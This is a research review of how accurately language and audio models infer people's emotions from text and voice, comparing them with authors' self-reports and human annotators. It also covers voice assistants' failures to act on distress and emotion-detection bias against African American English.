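The standard historical example is GoEmotions, a dataset that Dorottya Demszky and colleagues published in 2020. Crowdworkers labelled 58,009 Reddit comments, averaging 13 words each, with 27 emotions or "neutral". Alan Cowen, who argues for a richer set of facial expressions, was a co-author. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier datasets of emotion in text, and in 13 of them people other than the writers supplied the labels. The exception, from 1994, asked people to describe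 times when they had felt each of seven emotions.

A model trained on readers' labels estimates how likely a reader is to choose each label for a text. A safety system needs an estimate of how likely the writer is to feel each emotion. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that "I love morning classes" can express joy or annoyance. Suppose nine in ten readers label it as joy, but half the people who write it are being sarcastic. A model that gave joy a 90% probability would do as well as possible on a test made of readers' labels, but its answer of "joy" would be wrong for half the writers.

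Large language models might avoid this problem, because much of their training text consists of people describing their own feelings. Testing whether they do requires texts whose writers have labeled their own emotions.

### Readers compared with authors

Li and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded screenshots of 729 of their own posts from the past year and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed. They chose from the 28 GoEmotions categories (including neutral). Six annotators also labelled each post. Three shared the age group, gender and race of the post's author, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) labelled the same screenshots under similar instructions. The table compares each group's labels with the users' own, averaged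 over the categories.

| | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Annotators who shared the author's demographics | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators who did not | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

In the average category, the models found half of the cases that authors reported, and authors had not reported about six in ten of the cases the models marked. The models' advantage over human annotators came almost entirely from finding more of the cases that authors reported. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions. It was lowest for realisation, relief and approval, and relatively high for anger, love and sadness, which is mildly encouraging for safety uses. For sadness and grief, annotators who shared the author's demographics did as well as the models or better.

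The models also rarely labeled posts as neutral. Authors marked 6.3% of their posts as neutral, but a majority of the models did so for only 0.1%, or about one post. Many of the worst mismatches were posts that authors had marked as neutral but whose wording looked emotional to readers. A safety system with the same bias would intervene with people who report no emotion.

Readers identified emotions best when the writer named the feeling, as in "happy", or used a set phrase such as "thank you". They did badly with posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. They also struggled with Reddit comments shown without the surrounding discussion.

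The study's labels and scoring make readers look less accurate than they are. With 28 labels, choosing "excitement" when the author chose "joy" counts as two errors, a false label and a missed one. Li and colleagues therefore merged the labels into seven broad categories and rescored the models and annotators. The models' F1 rose to 0.54, and the two groups of annotators reached 0.47 and 0.45. Fine distinctions explain some of the readers' errors, but readers also often chose an emotion from a different broad category.

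Authors also make mistakes when labelling their own posts. The researchers judged that 9.2% of the authors' labels had no reasonable basis in the post, but kept those labels because no outsider can check what an author meant. Authors would presumably label some posts differently a second time, so even an ideal reader would score below 1.

Other features make the task easier than a safety system's. Writers labelled what they thought their post *expressed*, so readers were not penalised for missing feelings the writers had left out. Public posts also differ from private messages to a chatbot, where people may disclose things they would never publish. The customer-service study *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* comes closer to that setting. Its 179 participants typed to what they believed was an automated agent, although a human operator wrote the replies, and afterwards labelled their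 own messages from the first conversation. Outsiders agreed with them best on neutral, gratitude and anger, but their labels differed markedly overall, so the disagreement is not limited to public posts.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The models that Li and colleagues tested are now old. Shu and colleagues tested models of the same generation, but on a much larger scale. They collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, then hid the emotion words and had 14 models fill them in. In one post, the writer had just won a film role and was "afraid" because the director did not know that they had no acting experience. The models rarely found the exact word among 251 possibilities, but some identified the basic emotion behind it.

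The best evidence on newer models comes from *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), for which 1,000 people in the United States and Britain described a recent emotional event, with a chatbot helping to assemble the account, and labelled the emotions involved. Five strangers then labelled each of 500 accounts from the writer's point of view. Measured against the writers' labels for negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a macro-F1 of 0.51, GPT-5.2 had 0.50 and the strangers had 0.45. For positive emotions, the scores were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47 respectively.

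These scores are higher than the 0.40 in the earlier study, but the two are not comparable because the label lists differed, the accounts were long, and every account described an event that mattered to its writer. This personal significance probably raised the scores, since El-Tawil and colleagues found that models predicted speakers' own valence ratings best when the content was personally significant.

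A fairer comparison uses two models of similar size on the same accounts. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 0.46 for negative emotions and 0.40 for positive ones. Qwen 3.5 9B, from 2026, scored 0.51 and 0.47. Newer models therefore seem to infer authors' emotions somewhat better, although two models are weak evidence for a trend. They also now match human strangers on most of these measures and outperform them on some. Even so, the judgments of any reader, human or model, still differ greatly from the author's own. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

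Greater capability may not be enough, because the small Qwen model matched the much larger Claude and GPT models on negative emotions. The text may lack some of the information needed to infer emotion. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding the writer's own explanation of the event, including why it was important, who was responsible and how much control the writer had. This improved most models' macro-F1. When the models wrote the explanation themselves, most did worse at identifying negative emotions, and GPT-5.2's average F1 per account fell by 0.10. The models tended to exaggerate the emotion in their explanations, which may have misled them. This suggests that asking the user what happened and why it matters is more useful for a chatbot than speculating at length about how they feel.

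The models also often missed positive emotions such as hope and gratitude. When the researchers scored each account separately, the strangers were better than every model at identifying positive emotions. A system that detects the despair in a message but misses the hope will overestimate the user's distress.

### Irony, idiom, quotation and code

Average scores don't show how well a system handles the most troublesome messages, those whose literal meaning differs from what the writer feels. Idioms are probably the easiest of these for a modern system. A filter that searches for "killing" will flag "this homework is killing me", but a language model trained on many uses of the phrase recognizes it as annoyance. Messages that start as an idiom and become literal are harder, such as "this job is killing me and I think I'll let it". Idioms also vary between languages and age groups, so a model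 that interprets one group's idioms correctly may misread another's.

Irony is harder because the literal and ironic readings can both be plausible. Someone who writes "Another Saturday night with just me and the fridge. Living the dream." could be lonely, or could be enjoying a quiet evening and making a joke. Research on sarcasm separates what authors intend from what readers perceive, and a model trained on readers' labels learns only what readers perceive. Irony can also exaggerate distress, as in "I'm devastated, they've stopped making my favourite crisps".

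Readers are likely to underestimate the emotion behind an understatement. "Bit of a rough week" might refer to a parking fine or to a death in the family. Sun and colleagues found that even when the accounts were detailed, strangers rated negative emotions as slightly less intense than did the people who had lived through the events. A model trained on strangers' ratings would learn the same bias.

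A quotation contains someone else's emotion. If a user writes, "My brother just texted me 'I can't do this anymore'. What do I say?", the despair is the brother's, and the user may be frightened. A crisis line could still be useful, but a notice to the user's emergency contact would name the wrong person. Shu and colleagues looked for feelings that writers attributed to themselves. They counted an emotion word only in patterns such as "I feel", "I am" or "feeling", because people also use emotion words about others. That rule works for most posts, but it would wrongly attribute loneliness to a user who pastes in the lyric "I feel so alone" and asks for a translation.

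Coded language can hide distress. If someone uses "feeding the cat" to mean self-harm, "fed the cat again last night" looks like a household chore. Widely shared codes eventually appear in a model's training data, but a model can understand a private code only if the user has explained it, as the Ash user who wrote in shapes and colours had done.

### Fiction and role-play

Companion apps, where people may talk to the same character for months, also make emotion harder to infer. A line like "The captain sinks to the deck and whispers that there is nothing left for her" may be part of a pirate story or a user's way of talking about themselves.

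Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, had to separate role-play from real distress to study how companion chatbots treat vulnerable users. They first discarded whole transcripts in which the user narrated a story or played a character unrelated to their own identity. This filter and another for very short chats reduced 553 donated Replika and Character.AI transcripts to 145.

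Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each remaining user message, reading up to four earlier turns for context. The available labels were distress with an outside cause, distress from within, a request for help, a statement of belief, and "not vulnerable". Its instructions were to label role-play without genuine distress as "not vulnerable". A lot of role-play remained after the first filter, making up 65.6% of the Replika replies that addressed neither distress nor a belief.

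Gemini's labels agreed with those of two of the researchers at kappas of 0.70 and 0.59, while the two researchers agreed with each other at 0.66. This agreement is respectable, but the figures pool every label for users and chatbots, and the researchers don't report accuracy separately for role-play. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 reread the messages marked "not vulnerable", and it flagged 0.72% of them, a little over 100 messages, as possibly containing a missed sign of vulnerability. The two models may miss the same signs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a human check would be.

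A product cannot copy the first stage of this method. Researchers can exclude a transcript after reading all of it, but a live system must decide in the middle of a scene, and ignoring the scene would leave the user unprotected. The second stage requires the model to recognise the user's own distress inside a story, which is the original problem. If a user expresses distress through the captain because saying it directly is too hard, the message may look exactly like fiction.

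### Classifiers of emotional chatbot use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab avoided some of these problems by classifying what people do in a conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) uses 25 prompts that ask a language model whether a particular cue is present, and the model answers yes, no or unsure. Five apply to the whole conversation and cover broad themes, such as loneliness or possible dependence on the chatbot. If a theme is present, narrower prompts check for related cues, such as whether the user seeks emotional support or the assistant uses a pet name.

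For some of the hard cases, the instructions tell the model to disregard the content of any story the user wants help writing and any image prompt. The story exemption does not clearly cover a user who is playing a character. The model may also answer "no" when a message is too short to judge, so a bare "I'm fine" would probably produce no flag. The researchers applied the classifiers to more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, all in English. They used transcripts of voice conversations, so a shaking voice had no effect on the result.

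The researchers checked the classifiers in two main ways. They tested each one against a small set of internal examples, but the paper gives no accuracy figures. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users, and those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for affection and for seeking support more often. Similarly, in a separate trial with 981 participants, people who reported more loneliness at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations.

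These checks support claims about groups, but a safety intervention depends on the classifier being right about a particular person. Phang and colleagues present the classifier's output as descriptive statistics rather than a precise account of individual interactions.

They also identify an error that grows with the length of a conversation. In the trial, a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags each message with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* messages is

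1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 1%, this is about 10% for 10 messages and 63% for 100. People who talk to a chatbot at length would therefore look more emotional even if they were not. As a correction, the researchers calculated how likely a random sample of *K* messages would be to include a flagged one. For a conversation with *N* messages, of which *m* are flagged, the score is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

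where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One flag in 100 messages then gives a score of 0.1 when *K* is 10, instead of a full 1. The overall pattern survived the correction, but the heaviest users scored relatively lower.

*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, tracked emotion through self-reports rather than automatic classifiers. Participants reported their mood frequently with emoji and completed an eight-question depression scale at the start, after one week and after two. The researchers thought that risky behaviour was easy enough to find in transcripts, but that text expresses emotional states too weakly for existing tools to follow them over time.

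## Inferring emotion from the voice

Researchers in speech emotion recognition train models to assign speech recordings an emotion label or scores for valence and arousal. Many voice assistants instead use audio language models, which can answer almost any question about a recording but have had far less training on emotion.

### From a waveform to a label

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that trace the air pressure at the microphone. Older systems reduced this list to features that researchers had picked by hand, such as average pitch. Newer ones pass it to a speech encoder, a neural network that has learned the patterns of speech from a large collection of recordings. The encoder WavLM produces a vector (a list of numbers summarising the sound) for every 20 milliseconds or so, so a two-second "I'm fine" becomes about 100 vectors.

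The system must then pool these vectors into one summary of the clip. A plain average would dilute a tremor that lasts a fifth of a second. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *ABHINAYA*, use attentive pooling, in which the network learns how much weight *a*ₜ to give each vector *h*ₜ. The weights add up to 1, and the summary consists of a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation:

μ = Σ *a*ₜ*h*ₜ and σ = √[Σ *a*ₜ(*h*ₜ − μ)²].

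A final layer converts μ and σ into a probability for each emotion. For dimensional labels, it produces a score on each scale instead.

During training, the network adjusts its weights until its output matches what annotators chose. Some teams train on all the annotators' votes rather than only the winning label, so a clip that two people called happy and one called neutral has a target of two thirds happy and one third neutral. In *MEDUSA*, Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that replacing the votes with a single label lowered macro-F1 by 8% on average. Either way, the model learns perceived emotions, like text models trained on readers' labels.

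### Acted and natural speech

Most of the widely used speech collections contain recordings of actors performing scripted emotions. The main alternative is MSP-Podcast, which contains short clips from podcasts. According to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026), its current version has 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers, and at least five people rated each clip.

Listeners agree more about the emotions in acted speech than in podcast speech. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a kappa of 0.48 for emotion labels in IEMOCAP, which contains acted conversations, and 0.23 in an earlier version of MSP-Podcast. Krippendorff's alpha for arousal was 0.68 for the actors and 0.27 for the podcasts, while for valence it was about 0.3 in both. Actors evidently convey arousal more clearly than people on podcasts do. A model trained on actors therefore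 gets cleaner labels and stronger cues than everyday speech provides.

Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026) report in *Audio System One Model* that a popular classifier, emotion2vec+ large, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.67 on 21 collections, many of them acted, but only 0.24 on podcast clips. The gap overstates how much acted speech raises scores, because the classifier's developers had trained it on 17 of the 21 collections and the emotion lists differed.

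Researchers have also tested many systems on speakers who appear in the training data, so a model can score well by learning how a particular actor plays anger. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) audits seven published set-ups on four collections of recordings, three of them acted. The published accuracies held up when training and test data shared speakers, but accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points when the test speakers were new.

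The audit attributes most of the published performance on acted speech to recognition of the speaker. That is plausible where accuracy fell by 63 points, but a fall of 7 points suggests that the model had learned much about emotion. Some of the loss may also occur because nobody can tell whether a stranger's voice is higher or shakier than usual. A safety system constantly deals with strangers, so the lower scores are the relevant ones. A product could learn each user's normal voice, but laws on biometric data may restrict that.

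### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

The best public test on natural speech is a contest at the 2025 Interspeech conference. Its main task was to assign one of eight labels (anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise) to podcast clips. The test set had 400 clips for each label, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| System | Input | Macro-F1 on the test set |
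|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Speech | 32.9% |
| ABHINAYA at the deadline (4th of 166) | Speech and transcript | 41.8% |
| MEDUSA (winner) | Speech and transcript | 43.2% |
| ABHINAYA after the deadline | Speech and transcript | 44.0% |

Both teams needed several models to reach these scores. MEDUSA combines 14, and ABHINAYA takes a majority vote among five. One of the five had completed only 3 of its 20 training rounds by the deadline, and the organisers scored the finished version afterwards.

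The averages hide large differences between emotions. On a validation set with equal numbers of each label, ABHINAYA's F1 score was 63% for happiness, 56% for sadness and 51% for anger, but only 26% for fear and 23% for contempt. One reason is that neutral clips outnumbered fearful ones by 26 to 1 in the training data.

The little success in detecting fear came mostly from the words. The two models that received only sound scored 12% and 17% on fear, while a general-purpose language model that read only an automatic transcript scored 29%, better than the full system. People on podcasts may often describe a frightening event in a fairly steady voice, and a transcript captures that description well. But a transcript misses the fear in a trembling "I'm fine", because only the sound conveys it.

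The test set also left out every clip on which the annotators had not agreed. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, report 15,932 such clips in the training data, or 19%. Excluding them makes sense for a contest, because there is no agreed answer to score against, but a voice assistant can't skip callers who are hard to read. If a fifth of real clips have no agreed emotion, a system that matches the agreed label on 44% of the others would match it on only about 35% of all clips.

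The annotators agree little with one another, so a score of 44% is not as poor as it looks. But the best systems still usually choose a different emotion from the majority of listeners when all eight emotions are equally common.

In the contest's other task, teams predicted the annotators' average ratings on scales of arousal, valence and dominance. Lertpetchpun and colleagues won with concordance correlation coefficients of 0.68, 0.64 and 0.50 respectively, compared with 0.64, 0.62 and 0.48 for the organisers' baseline. In the winners' own validation tests, adding a transcript improved valence more than arousal, which fits the idea that sound mainly conveys how agitated someone is. The scores show respectable agreement with listeners, but El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no agreement between a model's arousal scores and speakers' own ratings.

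Results from 2026 show no clear advance. Bellver-Soler and colleagues ran 14 systems on 3,113 clips from the newest version of MSP-Podcast. The two best scores were 0.402, from their own model with a transcript added, and 0.400, from a single-model version of MEDUSA's design. These scores are not directly comparable with the contest's because the clips differ.

### Audio language models

A general-purpose voice assistant has had much less training on emotion labels than these specialised systems. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six commercial and open systems recognise emotion without extra training. Speakers read short scripts that would make sense in several emotions, recording each script in three. A reviewer kept the clips in which the intended emotion came through, which left 280 clean recordings in American English, 40 for each of seven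 labels.

The six systems did poorly even on clear, acted speech. They averaged 35.1% correct, against 14.3% for guessing. The best, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 44.3%.

The systems mostly erred by missing distress, which is the error that matters for safety. They recognised only 15% of the fearful clips and called nearly half of them neutral. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 labelled 70% of all the clips neutral. Gemini recognised 70% of the sad clips but only a third of the fearful ones. "Fearful" labels were correct 78% of the time, so the systems missed fear far more often than they falsely reported it. That precision would fall in ordinary use, because fear is much rarer there than in the test, where one clip in seven was fearful.

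The open models that Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested on podcast clips did no better. Six of them scored between 0.16 and 0.31 without extra training. Their stated probabilities were also badly calibrated. A system that gave every clip the same probabilities, equal to how common each emotion is overall, would have matched the listeners' votes more closely than any of the six. These models are small (roughly five to nine billion parameters), and larger ones may be better calibrated. Training one of them on 169,000 labelled clips raised its score from 0.26 to 0.36, so part of the weakness comes from a lack of training on such clips.

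### Sound or words?

Some of the success of audio language models comes from the speaker's words. When Bellver-Soler and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, only the transcripts of the podcast clips, it scored 84% as high as it had with the audio.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark that separates emotional cues in the words from those in the voice. It draws on existing collections and has four conditions. In one, speakers say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotions. In the others, the words match the emotion in the voice, conflict with it (as in sarcasm), or are absent because the clip contains only a laugh, a sigh or a similar sound. The table shows the best result among five models that received only the audio, next to the score for always choosing the most common emotion.

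| Condition | Best model | Commonest emotion every time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 34.9% | 16.9% |
| Words match the voice | 42.4% | 26.5% |
| Words conflict with the voice | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Sounds without words | 22.7% | 32.6% |

When the words were neutral, four of the five models did better than always choosing the most common emotion, so they got some information from the voice. With sarcasm, the models tended to notice the conflict between words and voice but labelled nearly everything ridicule or frustration. They did worst on sounds without words, even though people usually recognise emotion more easily in these than in speech. Many of the models' wrong answers were "neutral".

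Words can also override what a model has detected in the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 34.0% on neutral sentences read with emotion, but only 19.8% when the researchers added a transcript, even though the transcript only repeated what was already in the audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, from 34.9% to 41.7%. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may weigh words and sound differently.

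### Where the information goes

A model could fail to report that a voice is sad because its encoder discarded that information, or because later parts of the model did not use it. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used linear probes in *Heard but Not Heeded* to find out which. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations without changing the network. If the probe can distinguish sad speech from happy speech, the activations contain information about the emotion.

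The researchers used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. In all four open models they examined, probes on the later layers of the encoder identified the style of an unfamiliar speaker 82% to 85% of the time. The researchers also asked the three models that could answer questions to describe the speaker's tone. Qwen2-Audio was right 20% of the time, Chroma-4B 23% and Qwen2.5-Omni 54%, compared with 14% for random guessing.

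In Qwen2-Audio, probes could recover the speaking style about 79% of the time throughout the language model that writes the answer, but the answers reflected the words rather than the style. The model described "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. Chroma-4B called the line angry even when the speaker was laughing.

Qwen2.5-Omni relied much more on the sound and recognised 94% of whispers. Its developers had also trained it to produce speech, which may have led it to preserve information about how speech sounds. But even this model recognised only 30% of sad readings, and the other two recognised 4% and 2%.

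Part of the gap between the probes and the models' answers comes from the method. The probes were trained on labelled examples of the seven styles, while the models had to describe the tone in their own words, which the researchers then sorted into categories. A probe can also detect information that the model has no way to use. But if the encoder already captures most of the style, developers may be able to improve the answers by training only the rest of the model.

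### What voice assistants do with what they detect

What matters for a safety intervention is whether a system acts on the voice. Bartelds and colleagues tested four commercial speech-to-speech systems: Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2. The emergency dispatcher who hangs up on a crying caller came from one of their three scenarios. In the second, the system played a bank officer checking an $8,400 transfer with a customer who authorised it in a frightened voice. In the third, it played a food-drive recruiter speaking to someone who agreed in a mocking tone to volunteer.

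Each scenario also had a control version in which the caller said the same opening words calmly or sincerely. After the opening, GPT-5.5 wrote the caller's lines without naming the emotion, and a speech synthesiser spoke them in the same tone. Five people listened to the opening clips to check them. They heard the intended emotion in all 15 judgments of the crying, frightened and sarcastic clips, but also in 4 of 15 judgments of the controls.

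The researchers ran each version five times on each system, for 20 runs per version. They then repeated the runs with a stronger instruction that told the system to attend to how the caller sounded and not to act on the words alone if the tone suggested distress, coercion or insincerity.

| Caller | Acted on the words, emotional voice | Acted on the words, control voice | Took the protective action, emotional voice and stronger instruction |
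|---|---|---|---|
| Crying, says everything is fine | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Frightened, authorises a transfer | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sarcastic, agrees to volunteer | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The protective action was to keep the line open, escalate the transfer or decline to enrol the caller. Without the stronger instruction, the systems did what the caller literally asked in 119 of 120 runs, so tone made almost no difference to their decisions.

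Most of the systems did much better when asked directly about the voice. The researchers asked these questions about fear and sarcasm as well as distress, with 20 attempts per clip. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus answered yes every time for the emotional clip and never for the control. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini Live also detected the emotions reliably, though they sometimes answered yes for a control. The systems must have used the sound, because a language model given only the written words never answered yes for distress or fear, and answered yes only 5 times in 20 for sarcasm.

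Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was the only system that could not reliably tell the clips apart. It called the crying caller distressed in all 20 attempts, but also called the calm one distressed in 15. It called both bank customers frightened every time. It called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 attempts, but the sarcastic one in only 4. Yet it made the same decisions in the three scenarios as the systems that could tell the clips apart.

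GPT Realtime 2 could succeed here despite scoring 28% on VocalAffectBench because judging whether a sobbing person sounds distressed is much easier than choosing among seven emotions, and the question directs the model to the voice. Since the question gives that direction, a correct answer does not establish that the systems detected the distress during the call and then ignored it. They may extract such information only when asked. Koduru and colleagues found that information can be present inside a model without affecting its answer, which is consistent with either explanation. The practical result is the same in both cases, because nobody in a live call asks the assistant how the caller sounds.

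The prompts may explain some of the failures. The dispatcher's instructions described a "short, routine callback", which encourages the system to end the call quickly. That can't explain the food drive failures, where all four systems enrolled the sarcastic caller every time even though the instructions told them to listen for whether the caller's agreement matched their actual willingness.

The stronger instruction worked well only in the bank scenario. There, it made the systems respond to the voice rather than simply become more cautious, since each system still approved the calm customer's transfer in four of five runs. A milder instruction, to pay attention to how the customer sounded, was less useful. With it, GPT Realtime 2 escalated three of five transfers whether the customer was frightened or calm. In the dispatcher scenario, the instructions led the systems to mention the caller's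 distress more often, but they still ended the call.

An assistant's remarks about a voice are also weak evidence of what it detected. With the stronger instruction, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash told one frightened customer that their tone sounded "very pressured", although in the direct test it had called both the calm and the frightened customer frightened. In a separate test, speakers with five different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Most systems named the country in the passage and cited pronunciation details that were not in the recording. When older-sounding adults read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 typically estimated their age at about five.

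These failures are hard to find afterwards because the transcript looks normal. A company that audits its voice assistant by reading transcripts would see a caller say everything was fine and a dispatcher politely end the call.

### A larger test

Three scenarios are too few to show how widespread the problem is. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 systems on 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including healthcare, banking and emergency services. Each scenario has one transcript and at least two recordings of it, and the correct action usually depends on which recording the system receives. The recordings often differ in the speaker's emotion, but the difference can also be a second voice, a background noise or the speaker's age.

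Mangla's main test asks whether a system uses the sound at all. Let *A* be a system's score with the audio and *T* its score with an exact transcript. For comparison, a second set-up transcribes the audio automatically and passes only the text to a language model, with scores *A*₀ and *T*₀. The system's gain from the sound is

(*A* − *T*) − (*A*₀ − *T*₀).

Subtracting the second bracket removes any change caused by transcription errors. Of the 23 systems that could also run on text, 11 had a gain clearly above zero. Only one of seven commercial systems for live conversation did, and neither of the OpenAI systems that could be tested passed. The median system was correct on 34% of the calls with a cue, the same as the set-up that received no audio.

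When the sound called for protection, the systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time. When nothing was wrong, they took an unnecessary protective action 12% of the time. About 20 volunteers who played the same scenarios as a game made the first error 18% of the time and the second 21%. The comparison is rough, because the players were told that the voice mattered but did not see the policies that the systems had.

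The systems also responded to some emotions far more often than others. Mangla examined the four best systems that could report what they heard. These systems ignored only 6% of theuses of acute alarm they correctly identified, such as panic or gasping, but 52% of the quieter states, such as confusion, resignation or slurred speech. In one scenario, an older person says "I'm alright, dear" in a slurred voice during a check-in call, and the policy requires a welfare check. All four systems identified the slurring but carried on as usual. A user who says "I'm fine" in an unsteady voice is closer to this case than to one of panic.

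The four systems outscored the transcript-based set-up by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the instructions stated what to do about the caller's emotion, but had no advantage when the instructions left this unstated. Mangla then gave Gemini 3.7 Flash both the missing rule and a written description of the caller's voice, and its share of correct actions on emotional calls rose from 40% to 83%. This is an upper limit, because the description came from the script for the recording and a real system would have to produce its own. When Gemini wrote its own notes before acting, the notes tended to understate the emotion and barely improved its decisions.

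This result helps explain why instructions worked in only one of Bartelds and colleagues' scenarios. A bank has a familiar procedure for a customer who may be under pressure, but a dispatcher instructed "do not end the call" still has to work out what to do next. Developers who want an assistant to respond to a shaking voice should probably specify exactly which action it should take.

Mangla's recordings are also mostly synthetic, and some of the cues may be hard to hear. For most clips, only a Gemini model checked that the cue was audible. On 61 clips that people also checked, the model and the people agreed only a third of the time, though listeners identified the intended cue in 78% of their judgments overall. The comparison of alarm with quieter states was exploratory, since Mangla chose the grouping after seeing the data. It needs repeating with real callers, whose distress may be less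 obvious than distress in a synthetic voice.

### When voice, words and face disagree

One possible remedy is to combine several channels, so that a system can detect when the voice doesn't fit the words. The Interspeech results support this, because the best entries combined sound with transcripts. ABHINAYA's five models together reached 44%, while its best single model, which used only sound, reached 35%.

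Combining channels is useful only if their disagreements are informative. The text, audio and face models that Larsen and colleagues compared gave the same label to only 4.18% of IEMOCAP utterances and three different labels to 54%. This is only slightly more consistent than three models choosing independently and at random among seven emotions, which would all agree on 2% of utterances and all differ on 61%.

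Larsen and colleagues used off-the-shelf models that different developers had trained on different data, so the models' disagreement half the time does not show that people's voices, words and faces express different emotions that often. The audio model could not output "disgust", and each model had its own biases, such as the text model's tendency to answer "neutral". These biases alone would produce many disagreements. Models trained on the same labelled recordings would probably agree much more often.

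The recordings are also acted. Actors tend to give clear, typical expressions, so their voices and faces may match better than those of people in ordinary conversation, who have more reason to hide what they feel. Natural conversation could therefore contain more real conflicts between voice and face, even if better models produced fewer false ones.

The face model's label often changed in the middle of an utterance, and its uncertainty rose around each change. Someone may look worried for a moment and then smile while finishing the sentence, so two models that each give one label to the whole utterance can disagree even if each is correct for part of it. A majority vote among the three models would produce no label for more than half of the utterances.

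## Errors across cultures, languages, ages and other groups

A detector with a good average score can still work badly for some groups of users. This has three main causes. People in different groups may express the same emotion differently, which would help explain why listeners are worse at recognizing emotion in voices from other cultures. Annotators may misread some groups more than others, and a model trained on their labels learns the same mistakes. The training data may also include too few people from a group for the model to learn how they sound or write.

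The right remedy depends on the cause of the errors. Collecting more recordings of a group helps if there are too few, but not if the people labelling them misread the group's emotions. Most studies measure only the combined effect of the causes, though a few come close to isolating one.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

Suppose a voice system gives each user a distress score and flags anyone who scores above 1. In group A, calm users score 0 on average and distressed users score 2. Individual scores follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1.

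In group B, everyone scores half a point higher, perhaps because people in this group usually speak louder. In group C, calm users average 0.5 and distressed users 1.5. The model separates the two states less well in this group because the developers had few recordings of such voices. The table shows the results for 1,000 users in each group, 50 of whom are distressed.

| Group | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Missed cases |
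|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 16% | 151 | 8 |
| B | 31% | 7% | 293 | 3 |
| C | 31% | 31% | 293 | 15 |

The system flags calm users in groups B and C about twice as often as in group A, but the problem is easy to fix only in group B. Raising the threshold to 1.5 for group B would give it the same error rates as group A. In group C, a threshold of 1.5 would also reduce the false-alarm rate to 16%, but the system would miss half of the distressed users.

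### African American English

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, found this kind of gap in text. They sampled 875 tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. About half contained many features of African American English, such as "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday"). For those tweets, the researchers used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect, and for the rest they used labels from all 12 annotators.

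SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false-alarm rate for anger of 60% on the dialect-heavy tweets and 25% on the others. Both rates are high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present at a score of only 0.05. But GPT-4o mini, which named emotions directly, also had a false-alarm rate for anger 2.8 times as high on the dialect-heavy tweets. On those tweets, GPT-4o mini also missed joy four times as often, and SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often. A safety system with these faults could treat a joking user as hostile and overlook a sad one.

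This study mainly shows how annotators interpret a group's language. Swear words and a reclaimed slur influenced annotators from outside the community more than they influenced speakers of the dialect. The four best models generally agreed more with the outside annotators, including on anger and joy. The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that annotators who shared an author's demographics had a small advantage.

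The choice of annotators probably did not create the gap in anger. Speakers of the dialect identified more of every emotion except disgust, so some of the models' apparent false alarms should have counted as correct. But three people cannot represent a community, and about a quarter of the dialect-heavy tweets had only one annotator. The tweets are also more than a decade old, and the models are not current.

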